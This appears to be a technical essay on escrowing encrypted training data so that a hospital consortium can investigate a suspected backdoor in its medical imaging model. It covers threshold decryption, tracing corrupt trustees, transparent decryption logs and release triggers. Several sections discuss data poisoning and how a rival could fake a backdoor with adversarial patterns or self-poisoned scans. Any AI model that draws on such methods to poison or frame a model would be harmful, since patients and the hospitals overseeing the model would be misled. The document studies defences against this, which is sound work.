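Identifying one seller leaves at least two guilty trustees in place. Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, prove that catching more of them with existing tracing techniques requires larger encrypted messages. For a threshold *t*, the message size needed to catch *a* sellers grows at least in proportion to (*a* − 1)/(*t* − *a* + 1), as long as *a* is not too close to *t*. With a threshold of 100, this expression is about 1 for 50 sellers and about 8 for 90. Catching all but a small, fixed number of sellers requires a message size that grows at least in proportion to *t*.

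They also construct a scheme that can catch *t* sellers, with message size proportional to *t*². The messages would be large for a big committee, but the hospitals' threshold is only three. Another design catches nearly all the sellers with much smaller messages, but its security proof assumes a perfect method of hiding how a program works, so it is mainly of theoretical interest.

*Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited* (Bormet, Faust and Othman, 2026) shows that existing tracing techniques are also vulnerable when the buyer is another trustee. Its remedy is again to identify several sellers.

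Tracing suits the hospitals less well than the blockchain systems that Boneh, Partap and Rotem mainly have in mind. New encrypted transactions keep arriving on a blockchain, so a buyer needs a program that can decrypt them. The hospitals' deposit never changes, so three corrupt trustees who got hold of the locked data keys could unlock all one million and sell them as a 32-megabyte list, leaving an investigator with no decoder to test.

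Boneh and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with sellers who keep the decoder and decrypt messages on request, because these sellers can stop answering when they notice a test message. Boneh and colleagues argue that buyers may dislike such a service because the sellers see the contents first. However, somebody who wants stolen patient scans has little reason to care about that.

Traitor tracing would therefore give the hospitals a modest deterrent. Keeping the encrypted scans away from the trustees matters more, because corrupt trustees would then also have to bribe or break into the escrow agent.

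### Refreshing shares and replacing trustees

A thief can steal key shares from three trustees one at a time. *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem) describes an attacker who steals one share a week and has enough after *t* weeks, where *t* is the number of shares needed. Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung introduced the standard defence, in which the trustees regularly change their shares without changing the key.

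They do this by jointly creating shares of zero and adding them to the old shares. In the small example, they might add the polynomial x + 2x², which is zero at x = 0. The shares change from 15, 16, 10, 14 and 11 to 1, 9, 14, 16 and 15. Trustees 1, 2 and 3 now compute 3·1 − 3·9 + 14 = −10, which is again 7 modulo 17. A thief who has old shares from trustees 1 and 2 and a new one from trustee 3 gets 3·15 − 3·16 + 14 = 11, which is the wrong value.

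Refreshing the shares doesn't change the public key, so the escrow agent doesn't have to re-encrypt anything. But it works only if the trustees delete their old shares, because any three shares from the same period can still be combined to recover the private key. The trustees could refresh the shares every month, which would give a thief one month to steal three.

Trustees will also retire, go out of business or lose their shares over the years that the deposit exists. Benaloh and colleagues describe further procedures for removing and adding trustees. To remove a trustee, the others refresh their shares, so that the departing trustee's old share can't be combined with theirs. To add one, the existing trustees jointly compute a new share without assembling the key. The hospitals should replace a trustee as soon as one leaves, because each unfilled place brings the number of remaining shares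 closer to falling below three.

Three former trustees who secretly kept shares from the same period could still open the deposit. The hospitals should therefore stagger the trustees' terms so that no more than two leave between refreshes.

Refreshing is harder to combine with tracing, because tracing needs something in each trustee's key that stays linked to that trustee. Boneh, Partap and Rotem solve a related problem for threshold signatures that identify the signers, but their schemes do not support decryption.

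### Encryption that must outlast quantum computers

The escrow agent deletes the deposit after about four years, but a thief who has copied it can keep the copy much longer. With a large quantum computer, the thief could calculate the private key from an ElGamal public key, unlock the data keys and read the scans. No such computer exists yet, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials take the quantum threat seriously because some data collected today could still do damage if someone decrypts it in a decade. Patient scans can remain sensitive for a lifetime.

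Shamir's scheme is not at risk, because two shares contain no information about the secret. The scans are encrypted with random 32-byte keys, and this encryption should also remain secure. The weak point is the public-key encryption that protects the data keys.

The main replacements, including the US standard ML-KEM, rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions in which certain problems seem hard even for quantum computers. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack, found by one of its AI models, on the kind of structured lattice ML-KEM uses. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by CIRG, a group that reviews cryptographic incidents, concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation against ML-KEM than earlier attacks, which were already far out of practical reach. But CIRG expects improvements. It recommends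 continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using the highest security level possible, combining methods based on different mathematics, and making each method easy to replace.

Two days later, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that these discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, according to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), which found no public record of a practical break of any encryption in use.

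Threshold decryption is harder with lattices than with ElGamal. *Lattice-based Threshold Traitor Tracing with Public Traceability* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2026) explains that a trustee's partial result can leak information about its share. The trustee can hide this by adding a lot of random noise, but the whole system then has to use much larger numbers. The paper's own scheme resists quantum computers and lets anyone do the tracing. It uses unstructured lattices, for which Anthropic found no better attack.

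With only five trustees, the hospitals can use a simpler method. The enclave splits each data key into five Shamir shares and encrypts each share with a different trustee's ML-KEM public key. The enclave already processes the unencrypted scans, so letting it create the shares requires no extra trust. At the highest security level, each encrypted share takes up about 1.6 kilobytes, so the shares for a million scans take up about 8 gigabytes. But the trustees can't refresh these shares, so a thief could collect three trustees' private keys over several years.

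The hospitals can get both kinds of protection by making each data key the sum of two random numbers. The enclave encrypts one number with threshold ElGamal, whose key shares the trustees refresh every month, and the other with the five ML-KEM keys. Recovering the data key requires both numbers, so neither stealing the ML-KEM keys over time nor breaking ElGamal with a quantum computer is enough on its own.

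## Making every decryption visible

A threshold limits who can open the deposit, but it doesn't let the hospitals know whether anyone has. If three trustees and an accomplice at the escrow agent decrypted Hospital D's scans, the deposit would look the same afterward.

A paper envelope works better in this respect. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, recalls that as a teenager he wanted to go out without telling his parents where. They agreed that he would leave the details in a sealed envelope, which they could open if he did not come home. If he came back on time, he could see that the seal was intact.

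If someone has both an encrypted file and its key, nobody else can detect whether they have decrypted the file. Ryan therefore proposed locking the key inside a hardware device that decrypts only after the request has been recorded in an append-only log. This approach is known as transparent decryption.

### How a trustee checks a request

Ryan's original design had a single device. In the version that Cheval and colleagues describe, several trustees hold shares of the key, and each trustee is a simple automatic program. It stores only its key share, a signing key and the last log root it has seen. To open some of Hospital C's scans, the arbiter and the trustees would do the following:

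1. The arbiter adds a signed request to the log, listing the hashes of the locked data keys.
2. The log keeper sends each trustee the new root, an inclusion proof for the request, and a consistency proof from the trustee's stored root to the new one.
3. The trustee checks that the request is in the log and that the log has only grown.
4. If both checks succeed, the trustee computes its part of the decryption, sends it to the arbiter and stores the new root. Otherwise it does nothing.

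Storing the new root commits the trustee to a history that includes the request. If the trustee kept the old root, the log keeper could later remove the request, and the trustee would accept the shortened log next time.

The log keeper could still create a split view, with the request only in the trustees' version of the log. The signing key makes this detectable. Hospital D sends a trustee a new random number, and the trustee signs it together with its stored root. Because the number is new, nobody can reply with an old signature. Hospital D then asks the log keeper for a consistency proof between that root and Hospital D's copy of the log.

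Under the 3-of-5 threshold, every opening involves at least three trustees. If all five are honest, Hospital D needs answers from only three to detect an opening, because any two groups of three overlap. If two could be corrupt, Hospital D should ask all five, because the corrupt trustees might have needed only one honest trustee to complete the opening, and that could be any of the other three.

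The devices must also prevent their owners from restoring an earlier state. Otherwise a trustee could decrypt under a false log, go back to the old root and then pass Hospital D's check. A trustee may also want a backup of its key share, to avoid the kind of loss that ruined the IACR's election, but a copy on an ordinary memory stick works without a log entry. The backup should be in a second device of the same kind, and the hospitals should ask that device for signed roots too.

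Cheval and colleagues suggest that charities and foundations could run the trustees' programs and use attestation to show which code is running. Ryan suggests that an international group of companies with reputations to protect could jointly make the hardware. The trustees' devices, like their software, should come from different suppliers.

### What the hospitals can conclude from the log

Suppose an honest party encrypts a secret and somebody else later learns it. Cheval and colleagues prove that if the honest party can reach the log and verify its proofs, it will find a request there to decrypt the secret. This holds even if the requester and the log keeper are both malicious, but the trustees must follow their program.

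The computer-checked model leaves out threshold decryption and gives each trustee a complete key. The result should extend to the hospitals' arrangement if every opening needs at least one honest trustee, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

The property also assumes that nobody can learn the secret except by decrypting it. But each hospital also keeps its scans in its own archive, and the training enclave has processed all of them. A thief who copies Hospital D's archive leaves no trace in the log. If Hospital D finds no request in the log, it can conclude that nobody has used the trustees to read its scans, but the scans may have leaked in some other way.

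Cheval and colleagues assume that someone has decrypted the data whenever the log is out of reach or the proofs fail. The rule is harsh, but without it a log keeper could hide a decryption by switching off the server. Since servers also fail for innocent reasons, the hospitals could agree on a grace period of perhaps a week. After that, the affected hospital would treat its scans as exposed and follow its usual procedure for a data breach. The rule is still needed if each hospital keeps a full copy of the log, because a copy may lack the latest entries.

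The hospitals can choose how much detail the log shows. Ryan describes one kind of log that identifies each decrypted file and another that reveals only how many files someone has decrypted. Within the consortium, the log should identify the data keys so that each hospital can recognise its own. Clinics that use the model need only the number of decrypted files.

The idea is already used on a small scale. Cheval and colleagues mention a phone app that lets people share their encrypted location with chosen friends and relatives, and see whether and when those contacts look at it.

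### Catching offenders without framing the innocent

Somebody has to read the log and act on what it shows. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical*, by Li, Li and colleagues, describes a system called PORTEX that gives this job to a judge. An encryptor encrypts the data and sets the rules for opening them, a decryptor opens them, and the judge compares the log with the rules and imposes penalties. In the hospitals' case, the training enclave would be the encryptor and the arbiter would be the decryptor. The judge would have to be a third party, such as a regulator, because the arbiter shouldn't judge its own openings.

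Li and colleagues define two properties that such a system needs. Under *non-repudiation*, a decryptor who breaks the rules cannot escape detection and punishment. Under *non-frameability*, nobody can get an honest decryptor punished, even if the encryptor and the judge conspire. PORTEX achieves both mainly through signatures. The decryptor signs every request, and an enclave releases the key only after checking a proof that the signed request is in the log. This would prevent the arbiter from denying a request it made and a hospital from inventing one to frame the arbiter.

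PORTEX also prevents the decryptor from collecting keys in advance. The encryptor gives each message a random serial number, which the decryptor learns only on receiving the message. Each message needs its own key, so each decryption leaves its own log entry.

With 300,000 entries in the log, Li and colleagues report about 5.5 milliseconds for a decryption and 69 milliseconds for identifying a malicious decryptor. The 5.5 milliseconds can't cover a whole request, because the steps they list add up to about 67 milliseconds. At 67 milliseconds each, unlocking 1,000 scans one at a time would take just over a minute. The 69 milliseconds is the time needed to search the log once someone decides to look. If the judge checks only once a month, an improper opening can go unnoticed for a month.

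PORTEX relies on a single enclave to guard the keys, so Li and colleagues add precautions in case an attacker takes it over:

- The enclave supplies only part of each decryption key, and the decryptor completes it with a random number that the enclave never sees.
- Inspectors pose as ordinary users and check that every key comes with a log entry, and every log entry with a working key.
- If a second working key for the same message ever turns up, containing a different random number, the decryptor can use it to prove that the enclave cheated.

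Li and colleagues seem too optimistic in arguing that the split key keeps the data safe even if an attacker controls the enclave. In their encryption scheme, an attacker who has the enclave's master key can use a new random number to make a different key that opens the same message. The third precaution exists because of this, but it works only if someone finds the extra key, and a thief who secretly reads patient scans has no reason to show it to anyone. The inspectors can catch an enclave that cheats at random, but probably not one that cheats only for a particular customer.

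Five trustees protect the hospitals better, because breaking into one device yields only one share. The hospitals' yearly test decryption of a dummy scan can still serve as an inspection if the trustees don't know which scans are dummies.

### When a request must stay secret for a while

Suppose the arbiter suspects an employee of Hospital C. If the log shows a request for Hospital C's scans, the employee may erase the hospital's access records and the program that added the bright square. The scans in the deposit would be safe, but the erased records might have been the only evidence of who planted the backdoor.

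US courts have a similar problem when they order technology companies to hand over users' data. Judges often seal these orders so that suspects don't find out. In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) report that courts often forget to unseal orders after the seals expire, so temporary secrecy becomes permanent. They also cite a Brooklyn prosecutor whom police arrested in 2016 for allegedly forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest.

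Their design has a public log to which everyone involved must contribute:

- The judge posts a commitment to the order and the date when the seal expires.
- The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its data request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches the order. For example, the proof can show that both name the same email address, without revealing the address.
- The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with a proof that the order covers them.

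When the seal expires, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the commitment. Each proof is 287 bytes and takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes to make. Checking the simpler kinds takes a few milliseconds. If linking a request to its order would reveal too much, the agency can prove that the request matches one of 1,000 recent orders without saying which. Checking that proof takes about a third of a second.

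The hospitals could adapt the design as follows:

1. The arbiter writes a request that names the data keys and gives the reason, then logs a commitment to it with an expiry date 30 days away.
2. The arbiter privately sends the request and its salt to the trustees.
3. Each trustee checks the request against the commitment, makes the usual log checks and decrypts its part.
4. On the expiry date, the arbiter publishes the request and the salt, and the hospitals check them against the commitment.

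In the meantime, the arbiter could give the hospitals a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed request covers no more than, say, 2,000 scans. The trustees' programs could reject all new requests while an expired request remains sealed, to keep the arbiter from forgetting the expiry date.

With only five hospitals, the sealed entry may itself warn the guilty employee. If a new one appears a week after the radiologist reports the square, the employee will guess what it is about. *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors* (Kleppmann, 2021) suggests a remedy as part of a proposal for logging police access to encrypted messages. The log keeper publishes both real and fake entries on a fixed schedule, which hides when the real ones arrive.

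The arbiter could likewise log one sealed entry every Monday, using a fake one when there is nothing to open. A real request would wait up to a week. The arbiter would have to begin when the model goes into use, because starting after the radiologist's report would warn the employee. When the fake entries expire, the arbiter opens them too, so the hospitals eventually learn the true number of requests.

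Sealing has a drawback for innocent hospitals, because Hospital D can't tell for 30 days whether a request concerns its own patients. If the arbiter fails to reveal a request on time, Hospital D should assume that someone has read its scans, just as it should when it can't reach the log.

Sealed entries also don't help if everyone who handles a request agrees not to log it. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that an agency and a company could collude and log nothing. They rely on judges to ask for the log entries when the data turn up as evidence in court. The hospitals can similarly agree to disregard any finding based on scans opened without a log entry. This would remove the incentive to open scans secretly to accuse a hospital, but it would not deter someone who wanted to sell the scans.

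### The key-escrow objection

Many security experts would object to creating the deposit at all. Their argument dates back to the 1990s, when the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones whose keys government agencies would hold in escrow. Critics said the stored keys would attract thieves and tempt officials to misuse them. In the 2015 paper *Keys Under Doormats*, fifteen prominent security researchers made a similar case against giving police guaranteed access to encrypted data.

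In *Judge, Jury & Encryptioner*, Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler (2019) call the technical argument against letting someone else into a system a tautology, since the system becomes insecure precisely because someone else, who may be less trustworthy, now has access. They add that any central database is open to attack, however well protected.

They respond by making each use laborious. In their design for unlocking phones, custodians such as courts, civil rights groups and universities must approve each request. The police must then physically find several other phones, which the locked phone chose at random in advance, and use them to help unlock it. The police could do this for one serious case but not for millions of phones.

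Kleppmann responds with a design that has no master key. The messaging app on the suspect's phone checks that the warrant is in a public log, then uploads the data itself. Since each log entry covers only one device, the public would notice an attempt at mass surveillance.

Several parts of the objection are much weaker in the hospitals' case. Escrowed telephone keys would also have opened future calls, while the deposit contains a fixed set of scans that the escrow agent deletes after about four years. The hospitals agree to the arrangement, and each can see when someone uses it. An inquiry into an eight-month-old backdoor can also wait a few days, so the trustees can keep their devices switched off in a safe. By contrast, supporters of police access often describe a terrorist whose phone the police must unlock immediately, which requires keys that are ready at any hour.

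But the central point still applies. A thief could already attack each hospital's archive separately, but the deposit adds a single place that holds all million scans. The patients are also not members of the consortium, so the hospitals' consent doesn't count as theirs. Kleppmann's solution doesn't work here because it would require Hospital C to decrypt its own scans, which it might have destroyed.

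Limiting how many data keys the arbiter can use works better. The trustees' programs could allow 5,000 a month, for example. Unlocking the whole deposit would then take almost 17 years, and the arbiter could unlock at most 240,000 scans in four years. The limit would stop an arbiter, or a court pressuring one, from turning a narrow inquiry into a search of every patient's scan, but it would not stop a thief who extracted three key shares from the devices.

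Keeping the deposit is worth this risk for a model that could miss tumours at many clinics, but it would not be for a model that sorted appointment letters.

### After the scans are open

The log shows which data keys the arbiter requested, but not what the arbiter did afterward, such as whether it deleted the decrypted scans or sold them. The arbiter can also reuse a data key to decrypt the same scan a year later without creating a new entry.

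Ryan leaves these matters to separate rules on who may request a decryption and how they must treat the results. The hospitals can limit the damage by opening as few scans as possible and requiring the arbiter to examine them on a machine that blocks copying. However, no machine can stop someone from photographing scans shown on its screen.

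## Which events may open the deposit

Once an arbiter has seen a scan, the disclosure can't be undone, so the hospitals have to agree in advance on the triggers, the events that permit an opening. Software companies and their customers have negotiated similar terms for decades. A customer usually receives a program only in a form that a computer can run, while the supplier keeps the source code, the readable instructions that programmers need to repair or change the program. If the supplier closes, the customer may have no way to fix it. To guard against this, the supplier in a source-code escrow leaves a copy of the code with a neutral company, which gives it to the customer if certain events occur.

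### How source-code escrow works

Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021) is a contract between a supplier, a customer and Escrow London as the escrow agent. The supplier has 20 business days to hand over the complete code and the passwords for the cloud accounts that run the program, and must send a new copy after every release. It must also list the operating system, hardware and tools needed to rebuild the program, and name the people who know how it works.

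The customer can claim the code if any of these events occurs:

- The supplier seriously fails to support the program and doesn't put this right within ten business days of a written complaint.
- The supplier accepts a receiver or signs over its assets for the benefit of its creditors.
- The supplier files for bankruptcy, or someone else starts bankruptcy proceedings against it that it accepts or that are still open after 60 days.
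- The supplier closes, or stops maintaining the program in breach of its contract.
- The supplier sells its rights in the program, and the buyer doesn't offer the customer similar protection within 60 days.

Customers can negotiate additional release events. SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2000), a guide for technology lawyers, suggests including the loss of key engineers, a takeover by a competitor, or a fall in the supplier's cash below a set amount.

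To claim the code, an officer of the customer sends the agent a sworn or notarised statement of the facts, which the agent forwards to the supplier. The supplier then has ten business days to send "contrary instructions", a signed certificate that the event did not happen or that the supplier has dealt with it. If the supplier does not respond, the agent releases the code. *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021), from Escode, another escrow company, explains that this rule covers a supplier that has closed down.

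If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code and generally waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge. Either side can ask for arbitration. Under Escrow London's template, a single arbitrator decides only whether a release event existed, based on documents and without a hearing, and the loser pays the arbitrator's fees. The agent has no duty to check either side's claims, though the lawyer Frank McGinn says in Iron Mountain's *IDG research* that customers sometimes misunderstand this.

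Under a less common kind of escrow contract, the agent hands over the code as soon as the customer asserts that a release event has occurred, and the supplier can dispute the claim only afterwards. Raymond calls this "demand release" in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*.

### Incomplete deposits and rare releases

An escrow agent can check a deposit at several levels. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services* lists five:

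1. Confirm that the files are readable and free of viruses, and that the agent has any decryption keys.
2. List everything that a programmer would need to rebuild the program, and note what is missing.
3. Rebuild the program from the deposit.
4. Compare the rebuilt program with the one that the customer actually runs.
5. Run the rebuilt program in a copy of the customer's working environment and test it.

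Many deposits would fail these checks. Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed further input from programmers. Iron Mountain's undated *Escrow verification services FAQ* says that more than 76% of deposits sent in for analysis were incomplete. The company sold verification, and customers may be more likely to order a check when they have doubts, so the true share could be lower. But most of these suppliers had no reason to cheat, and often just forgot to include build instructions or other companies' tools. The risk of incomplete deposits is another reason to withhold the finished model until the escrow agent has confirmed every batch.

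Releases of escrowed source code are rare. A director at NCC Group, a large escrow provider, said in 2008 that it made "no more than about 50 a year" under 8,000 agreements, or about 0.6%. In the recession of 2009 the number rose by 150%, which Out-Law News (2010) estimated at around 125 releases. Mezrich (2001) argues in *Source Code Escrow* that customers may not need escrow at all because releases are so rare. However, counting releases misses cases in which a supplier improved its service because the customer could threaten to claim the code. A deposit of training data could likewise deter poisoning even if nobody opens it.

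Mezrich also criticises the limits on agents' liability. Escrow London's template caps the agent's liability at one year's fees, which would be little compensation for hospitals that had lost their only evidence. The agent can also be sold. NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business, and in January 2026 it announced the sale of its own escrow business, Escode, to an investment firm's funds (NCC Group, 2026). The hospitals should be able to move the deposit if a new owner has ties to one of them or to a trustee.

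### A trigger that bankruptcy law may cancel

US law makes bankruptcy a risky trigger for releasing source code, even though it is an obvious one. Raymond traces the problem to a 1985 case in which a bankrupt company, Richmond Metal Finishers, wanted to abandon a technology licence it had granted to Lubrizol. An appeals court allowed this, leaving Lubrizol with only a claim for money against the company. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. It lets customers keep their rights to licensed intellectual property, including rights under a separate escrow agreement, when the official in charge of the bankruptcy rejects the licence.

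But section 365(e) generally cancels contract terms that take effect solely because a company is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. Raymond, writing in 2007, found no ruling on which section prevails when bankruptcy is the only trigger for a release. Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, is more confident in its guidance *Source code escrow* that customers can enforce such agreements. Filing for bankruptcy also freezes attempts to take the company's property. In a 1987 case, a customer that ended its contract without first asking the court had to pay punitive damages. Raymond advises tying the release to something else, such as the supplier's failure to maintain the program.

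The hospitals' trigger would be a fault in the model, so section 365(e) should not affect it. The freeze could still cause trouble if Hospital C's creditors claimed that the encrypted scans belonged to the hospital. The contract should therefore give the consortium its own right to the encrypted copy from the moment the agent receives it. Section 365(n) might not help, since the arbiter is not using licensed technology. Insolvency law differs between countries, so the hospitals would need local legal advice.

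### Why a backdoor is harder to establish

A backdoor is harder to confirm than a bankruptcy, which anyone can look up in a public register and an arbitrator can verify from documents. A backdoor has to be inferred from how the model behaves, and the inference can be wrong even when the behaviour is real. Suppose Hospital D's screening unit has a scanner that prints a small bright square in the corner of every image. Nearly everyone who comes for screening is healthy, so the model may learn to associate the square with healthy patients. It would then misread tumour scans that the radiologist had marked with the square, as a poisoned model would.

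The arbiter might have to look at the training scans to tell these cases apart. Because the proof of poisoning is inside the deposit, the trigger can require only good evidence of a fault that poisoning would explain.

A software customer receives source code to use it, and under Escrow London's template keeps that right permanently. But the hospitals' arbiter needs the scans only long enough to examine them, and nobody else should get them. Opening the deposit also affects more people, including the innocent patients and the five suspects, at least some of whom are probably innocent.

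The hospitals should allow objections to opening the scans but have someone independent decide them by a short deadline. Neither of the release procedures used in software escrow suits this situation. If an objection blocks the opening until the dispute is over, a guilty Hospital C will always object and then drag out the proceedings. If the trustees instead open the scans on demand, the arbiter will already have seen an innocent hospital's patient data by the time the hospital wins its objection.

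### Who can block or abuse each trigger

| Trigger | Who can block an opening | Who can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that the arbiter can reproduce | An attacker who hides the pattern well enough that nobody finds it | A rival who finds a pattern that fools an honest model |
| A score above a set level in a detection test | An attacker who designs the poison to score low | Anyone who can run the test privately and adjust the evidence until it passes |
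| A majority vote of the five hospitals | Three hospitals that fear a scandal | Three hospitals that want to investigate a competitor |
| An order from the arbiter | An arbiter who is corrupt or too cautious | An arbiter who earns more from each investigation |
| A legal demand | A court that rejects or narrows it | People with unrelated aims, such as a business rival who sues to obtain data |

A vote by the hospitals is the worst choice for the clinics. The clinics use the model and their patients bear the harm, but they have no vote, and all five hospitals might prefer not to know whose data caused the harm. Somebody has to choose the threshold for a detection score, so it is less objective than it looks, and an attacker who knows the test can prepare for it.

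A reproducible fault is the best basis for opening the deposit because the arbiter can check it while the deposit is still sealed. The arbiter checks the complainant's copy of the model against the hash in the training report, then runs the model on fresh tumour scans with and without the suspicious pattern. The pattern must not cover the tumour, since hiding a tumour would change any model's answer.

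A rival could still stage an incident. Suppose Hospital B wants to know which patients Hospital C treats and how well it labels its scans. The hash check stops Hospital B from planting a backdoor in its own copy of the model. But researchers have shown that small computed patterns can fool honestly trained image classifiers, so Hospital B could search for one on the genuine model and report it as a backdoor. It could also poison its own scans before training and then report the resulting backdoor.

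The best protection is to remove the reward for staging an incident. The complainant should receive only the finding, not the scans, and the arbiter should examine the complainant's own contributions like everyone else's. Hospital B would then risk exposing itself without seeing any of Hospital C's data. The arbiter can also test the pattern on a comparison model trained on other data. If that model fails the same way, poisoning in the hospitals' pool is a less likely explanation. This check will catch only some staged incidents, because a rival can tailor a pattern to one model.

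### Why most openings would be mistaken

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose that the arbiter receives 1,000 complaints, of which 2 stem from poisoning. The test catches 90% of the genuine cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- genuine cases that pass: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8
- false alarms that pass: 998 × 0.01 = 9.98
- share of openings that are justified: 1.8 / (1.8 + 9.98) = 15%

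So about 12 complaints would lead to an opening, and about 10 of those openings would be unjustified. If each opening exposed the whole deposit, each unjustified one would needlessly give the arbiter access to a million patient scans.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real share of genuine complaints. If 20 in 1,000 complaints were genuine, about 65% of the openings would be justified.

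A second test can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's, but that is unlikely here, because Hospital D's printed square would pass any test that examines only the model's answers. With independent errors at the same rates, the second test would leave 1.62 genuine cases and 0.1 false alarms, so 94% of the openings would be justified. If half of the first test's false alarms were like Hospital D's and always passed the second test, about 5 would remain, and only 24% of the openings would be justified. To do much better, the arbiter needs a different kind of evidence, which means looking at part of the deposit.

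### Opening a little at a time

The hospitals can divide the evidence into stages, from least to most revealing about patients, and let the arbiter open each new stage only if the previous one supports the complaint.

**Log entries.** The arbiter reads the contribution log and the training report, which contain no scans. These records can end some cases at once, for example by showing that the suspected batch never went into the training run.

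**Derived records.** The trustees unlock fingerprints of the training scans, like those CalTrain keeps, and the arbiter looks for close matches to the misread scans. The enclave has to prepare these records at the end of training and add them to the encrypted deposit.

The trustees unlock the closest-matching scans, along with some chosen at random from every hospital for comparison. The arbiter can ask for whole batches later if these scans don't settle the matter.

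Suppose the derived records let the arbiter dismiss 80% of the false alarms while keeping 95% of the genuine cases. Of the 12 complaints that passed the test, the arbiter would then open scans for about 2 false alarms and 1.7 genuine cases, so nearly half of the openings would be justified. If each opening covers 1,000 scans, the false alarms would expose about 2,000 scans, compared with 10 million if the arbiter opened everything each time.

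The stages take time, but the clinics should stop using the model as soon as the arbiter has reproduced the fault, without waiting for the final result, because the fault endangers patients whoever caused it.

### Making frivolous complaints expensive

A complainant could pay a bond, a sum of money that the arbiter returns unless the complaint fails the test. Suppose a rival expects to gain *V* from an opening, has a probability *q* of passing the test and loses the bond *D* otherwise. The attempt loses money on average if

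*D* > *qV* / (1 − *q*)

If an opening is worth €100,000 to the rival and a careless complaint has a 1% chance of passing, a bond of about €1,010 is enough to deter it. If the rival can stage an incident that passes half the time, the bond would have to exceed €100,000, which no small clinic could afford. A bond therefore deters careless complaints but not skilled fraud. The hospitals can deter fraud with a separate penalty, since the most likely rivals are consortium members who have signed the contract.

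A loser-pays rule, like the one in Escrow London's template, would be a mistake here. In the example, 85% of the complaints that pass the test do not involve poisoning, so an honest clinic would usually have to pay. The arbiter should return the bond whenever the fault is real, whatever its cause. A clinic can first run much the same test on its own copy of the model, so it risks little by complaining honestly.

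### Complaints that wait for a second one

A clinic that has seen only one or two strange results may hesitate to accuse the hospitals that supply its software. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic address a similar reluctance in their law article *Information Escrows* (2012). For example, a victim of sexual harassment who doesn't want to be the only accuser can leave a sealed complaint with an intermediary, who forwards it only if someone else complains about the same person.

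The clinics could use a similar system for weak evidence. Each would send the arbiter a sealed report describing the pattern and the misread scans, without having to name the hospital it suspects. If another clinic reports the same pattern, the arbiter opens both reports and starts the test. Two independent reports are much better evidence than one, and neither clinic has to come forward alone.

Requiring complainants to wait for a second report would be dangerous. If ten clinics use the model and each has a 20% chance of noticing a genuine backdoor within a year, there is an 89% chance that at least one notices but only a 62% chance that at least two do. An attack on a single clinic may never produce a second report. Two dishonest clinics could also coordinate their stories. A complainant with a reproducible fault should therefore be able to proceed alone, and every three months the arbiter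 should ask anyone whose report is still sealed whether to keep waiting.

### A sample clause

The hospitals could write the rules into their contract as follows. The numbers are starting points for negotiation.

1. **Complaint.** Any hospital or licensed clinic may tell the arbiter that the model appears to have a backdoor. The complaint must include the model's hash, a description of the pattern and at least three misread scans. The complainant pays a bond of €1,000.
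2. **Test.** Within ten working days, the arbiter runs the model on 200 tumour scans that neither the hospitals nor the complainant have seen. The complaint passes if the model recognises at least 90% of the tumours without the pattern and fewer than half with it. The arbiter also tries the pattern on a comparison model and takes the result into account before going further.
3. **Log entries.** If the complaint passes, the arbiter returns the bond, warns every clinic and examines the contribution log and training report.
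4. **Objections.** Before anyone unlocks data, each hospital has five working days to object in writing. A reviewer whom the hospitals appointed before training decides within ten working days. If the reviewer misses the deadline, a named substitute decides within five. Silence counts as consent.
5. **Derived records.** If no objection succeeds, the trustees unlock the fingerprints for the arbiter.
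6. **Scans.** If the fingerprints support the complaint, the arbiter may request up to 500 of the closest matches and 100 random scans from each hospital, including the complainant if it is one. Any further scans require the reviewer's approval.
7. **Secrecy.** Only the arbiter may see the opened data. The arbiter gives the complainant the finding but no scans, and deletes all working copies 30 days after the case ends. The encrypted deposit stays with the escrow agent.
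8. **No veto.** A hospital's refusal, bankruptcy or unpaid bill does not stop an opening.
9. **Fraud.** Anyone who fabricates evidence pays the full cost of the investigation and compensates the hospitals it harmed.
10. **Legal demands.** Anyone who receives a legal demand for the deposit tells all the hospitals at once, unless the law forbids it, and hands over no more than the law requires.

The objections in point 4 would give a suspect three weeks' warning of a request. If the arbiter needs to keep the request secret from the suspect, the reviewer can examine it privately instead. The request would then go into the log as a sealed entry.

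### When the law demands the data

The hospitals cannot use a private contract to cancel a regulator's powers. Under *Article 74* in the European Commission's current text of the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems must give the authorities that supervise products on the market full access to the training, validation and testing data. An authority can demand only relevant data, and only as far as it needs them for its work. It may ask for remote access.

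The conditions for obtaining source code are stricter than those for training data. The authority must make a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also have exhausted the tests and audits that are possible with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover both the data and the code once the authority has them.

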